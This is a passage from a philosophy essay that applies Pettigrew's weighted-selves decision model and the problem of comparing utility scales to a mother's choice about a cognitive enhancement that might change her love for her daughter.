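Suppose for now that the daughter is in no danger, so the woman is choosing only between two lives for herself. Her present self rates staying as she is at 7 and the enhanced life at 4. Her enhanced self would rate the enhanced life at 9 and the old one at 2. Assume also that if she refuses, her later self will still rate staying at 7. This is a simplification, since adults' values shift even without an operation. Let w be the weight given to her present self's ratings and 1 − w the weight given to her later self's.

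On Pettigrew's rule, only selves who would exist under an option count towards its score:

- Enhancing: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- Refusing: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Enhancing is the better choice if w is below 0.4, which means the woman would have to care more about what her enhanced self wants than about what she wants now.

Pettigrew's own example has the same structure but different ratings. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she would always rate at 5, or a police officer, which she now rates at 3. Like the English police trainees, she would probably grow into the job and then rate it at 10. Policing is the better choice if her present self's weight is below 5/7, or about 0.71. This threshold is higher than the woman's because Aneri's present self has less to lose and her later self has more to gain.

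We could instead count how the enhanced self values both options, even though she will never exist if the woman refuses. Refusing then scores 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w, and enhancing scores higher whenever w is below 0.7. If the present and enhanced selves have equal weight, the woman should refuse on Pettigrew's count, by 7 to 6.5, but enhance on this one, by 6.5 to 4.5.

Pettigrew's count seems better. If the woman refuses, her enhanced self will never exist to find her life dull. If the preferences of merely possible selves counted, someone who had never taken heroin would have to consider how flat a sober life would seem to the addict she might have been. Bykvist's principle also excludes the enhanced self's low opinion of a life she would not be leading.

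The present self's rating of 4 doesn't show how much depends on what matters most to her, which is whether she would still love her daughter. Suppose she would rate an enhanced life at 8 if she still loved her daughter and at 0 if she didn't, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 4. Her enhanced self would rate her own life at 9 in either case. But the woman might give her present self a weight of 0.5 if her love survived and 0.8 if it didn't, because an indifferent self would have such different values from hers. The enhanced life then scores 8.5 if love survives and 1.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 5.15, well below 7. Enhancing would be the better choice only if the chance that her love survives were more than about 78 per cent. So under Pettigrew's method, her choice still depends heavily on whether Agar or Davies is right about what enhancement would do.

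Describing the outcomes in more detail can change the answer even when the weights stay the same. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. As he learns about her temperament, he will come to value the one he expects her to have and dislike the alternative, but for some years he may expect the wrong one. If he treats "being Sophie's parent" as a single outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates the outcomes by whether she is an introvert or an extrovert and by what he will come to believe, adopting scores 0. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. The woman can't do this for an enhanced self whose interests she may be unable to understand.

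### Whether the numbers can be compared

These sums are valid only if the woman's 7 and her enhanced self's 9 measure strength of desire on the same scale. The usual way of measuring utilities doesn't ensure this. We infer how much someone wants an outcome from the gambles she would accept in exchange for it, which tells us only how strong that desire is relative to her others. The zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

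The enhanced self's ratings of 9 and 2 could equally well be 6 and −1, which describe the same preferences. Enhancing would then score 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w, which is below 7 for every weight, so the woman should always refuse. If the ratings were 18 and 4 instead, she should accept whenever w was below about 0.79. If the enhanced self's ratings count towards both options, the choice of zero doesn't matter, because moving it raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, and the threshold stays at 0.7. Pettigrew points out that his method requires us to match both the zero and the unit.

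One way to match utility scales is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new horror becomes the zero of his scale and raises his utility for everything else, including lemon ice cream. But imagining worse tortures doesn't make ice cream more valuable to him. The method would be especially unreliable for an enhanced mind, which might imagine far better and worse things than we can.

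Pettigrew prefers to ask people to compare changes in their desires. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that her liking for a life as a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has changed by as much as the difference she used to feel between that life and the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgements like this would fix both the zero and the unit. He thinks people can reasonably make them.

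The woman's enhanced self might be able to make them too, if she remembered how strongly she once loved her daughter. Agar doubts she would remember her old life in the right way. But the woman has to decide before she is enhanced, so she would need to judge the strength of desires she has never had. Paul thinks people cannot do this even for parenthood.

If the two scales can't be compared at all, the formula gives no answer as long as the enhanced self has any weight. Moving the zero of her scale could reverse the result, even if both selves preferred the same option. The woman would then have to decide some other way. She could go by her present desires alone, or follow Paul and ask whether she wants the discovery. Or she could keep what she has because nothing has justified giving it up, which Cohen's conservative bias would support.

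### Advice to the mother

Suppose again that the daughter has a fatal illness and that nobody else can find a cure. The woman might rate refusing at 1 instead of 7, and her later self, in mourning, would presumably agree. Enhancing still scores 9 − 5w, which is at least 4, so with these numbers Pettigrew's formula favours accepting whatever weights she uses. The two selves' scales still have to be comparable, but only roughly, because accepting scores higher at every weight as long as the enhanced self's liking for her own life comes to more than 1 on the woman's present scale. The woman's rating of 4 for enhancing must allow for the chance that her enhanced self fails to find the cure or loses interest in looking for it. If that chance is high enough to bring the rating below 1, the two selves' ratings conflict again. If the illness is manageable and refusing is still worth about 7 to her,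 giving little weight to an indifferent self favours refusing, at least until the clinic can say more about the risk.

Ullmann-Margalit offers less direct help. She would tell the woman not to expect decision theory to settle the matter or be surprised if she ends up picking. Paul would have her ask whether she wants to find out who she will become. A mother who wants her daughter to live might well answer that she doesn't want to find out but would go ahead anyway.

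Bykvist's principle favours whichever life she would like more while living it. If refusing meant years of grief, that would probably be the enhanced life. But the principle counts the daughter's death only through her mother's feelings, so avoiding that grief would count in favour of the operation even if the enhanced self never looked for a cure and was happy only because she had stopped caring.

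Parfit's view makes the operation look more like a sacrifice. If the woman would not survive in the sense that matters without her love for the girl, she would be risking her own survival to give her daughter a chance, as many parents would. She would also be leaving the girl in the care of someone with her mother's face and memories but no love for her, so she should get her husband's promise first. If the illness leaves enough time, Callard's account suggests trying a slower way of learning what the cure requires, so that the woman could see what she was becoming and turn back.
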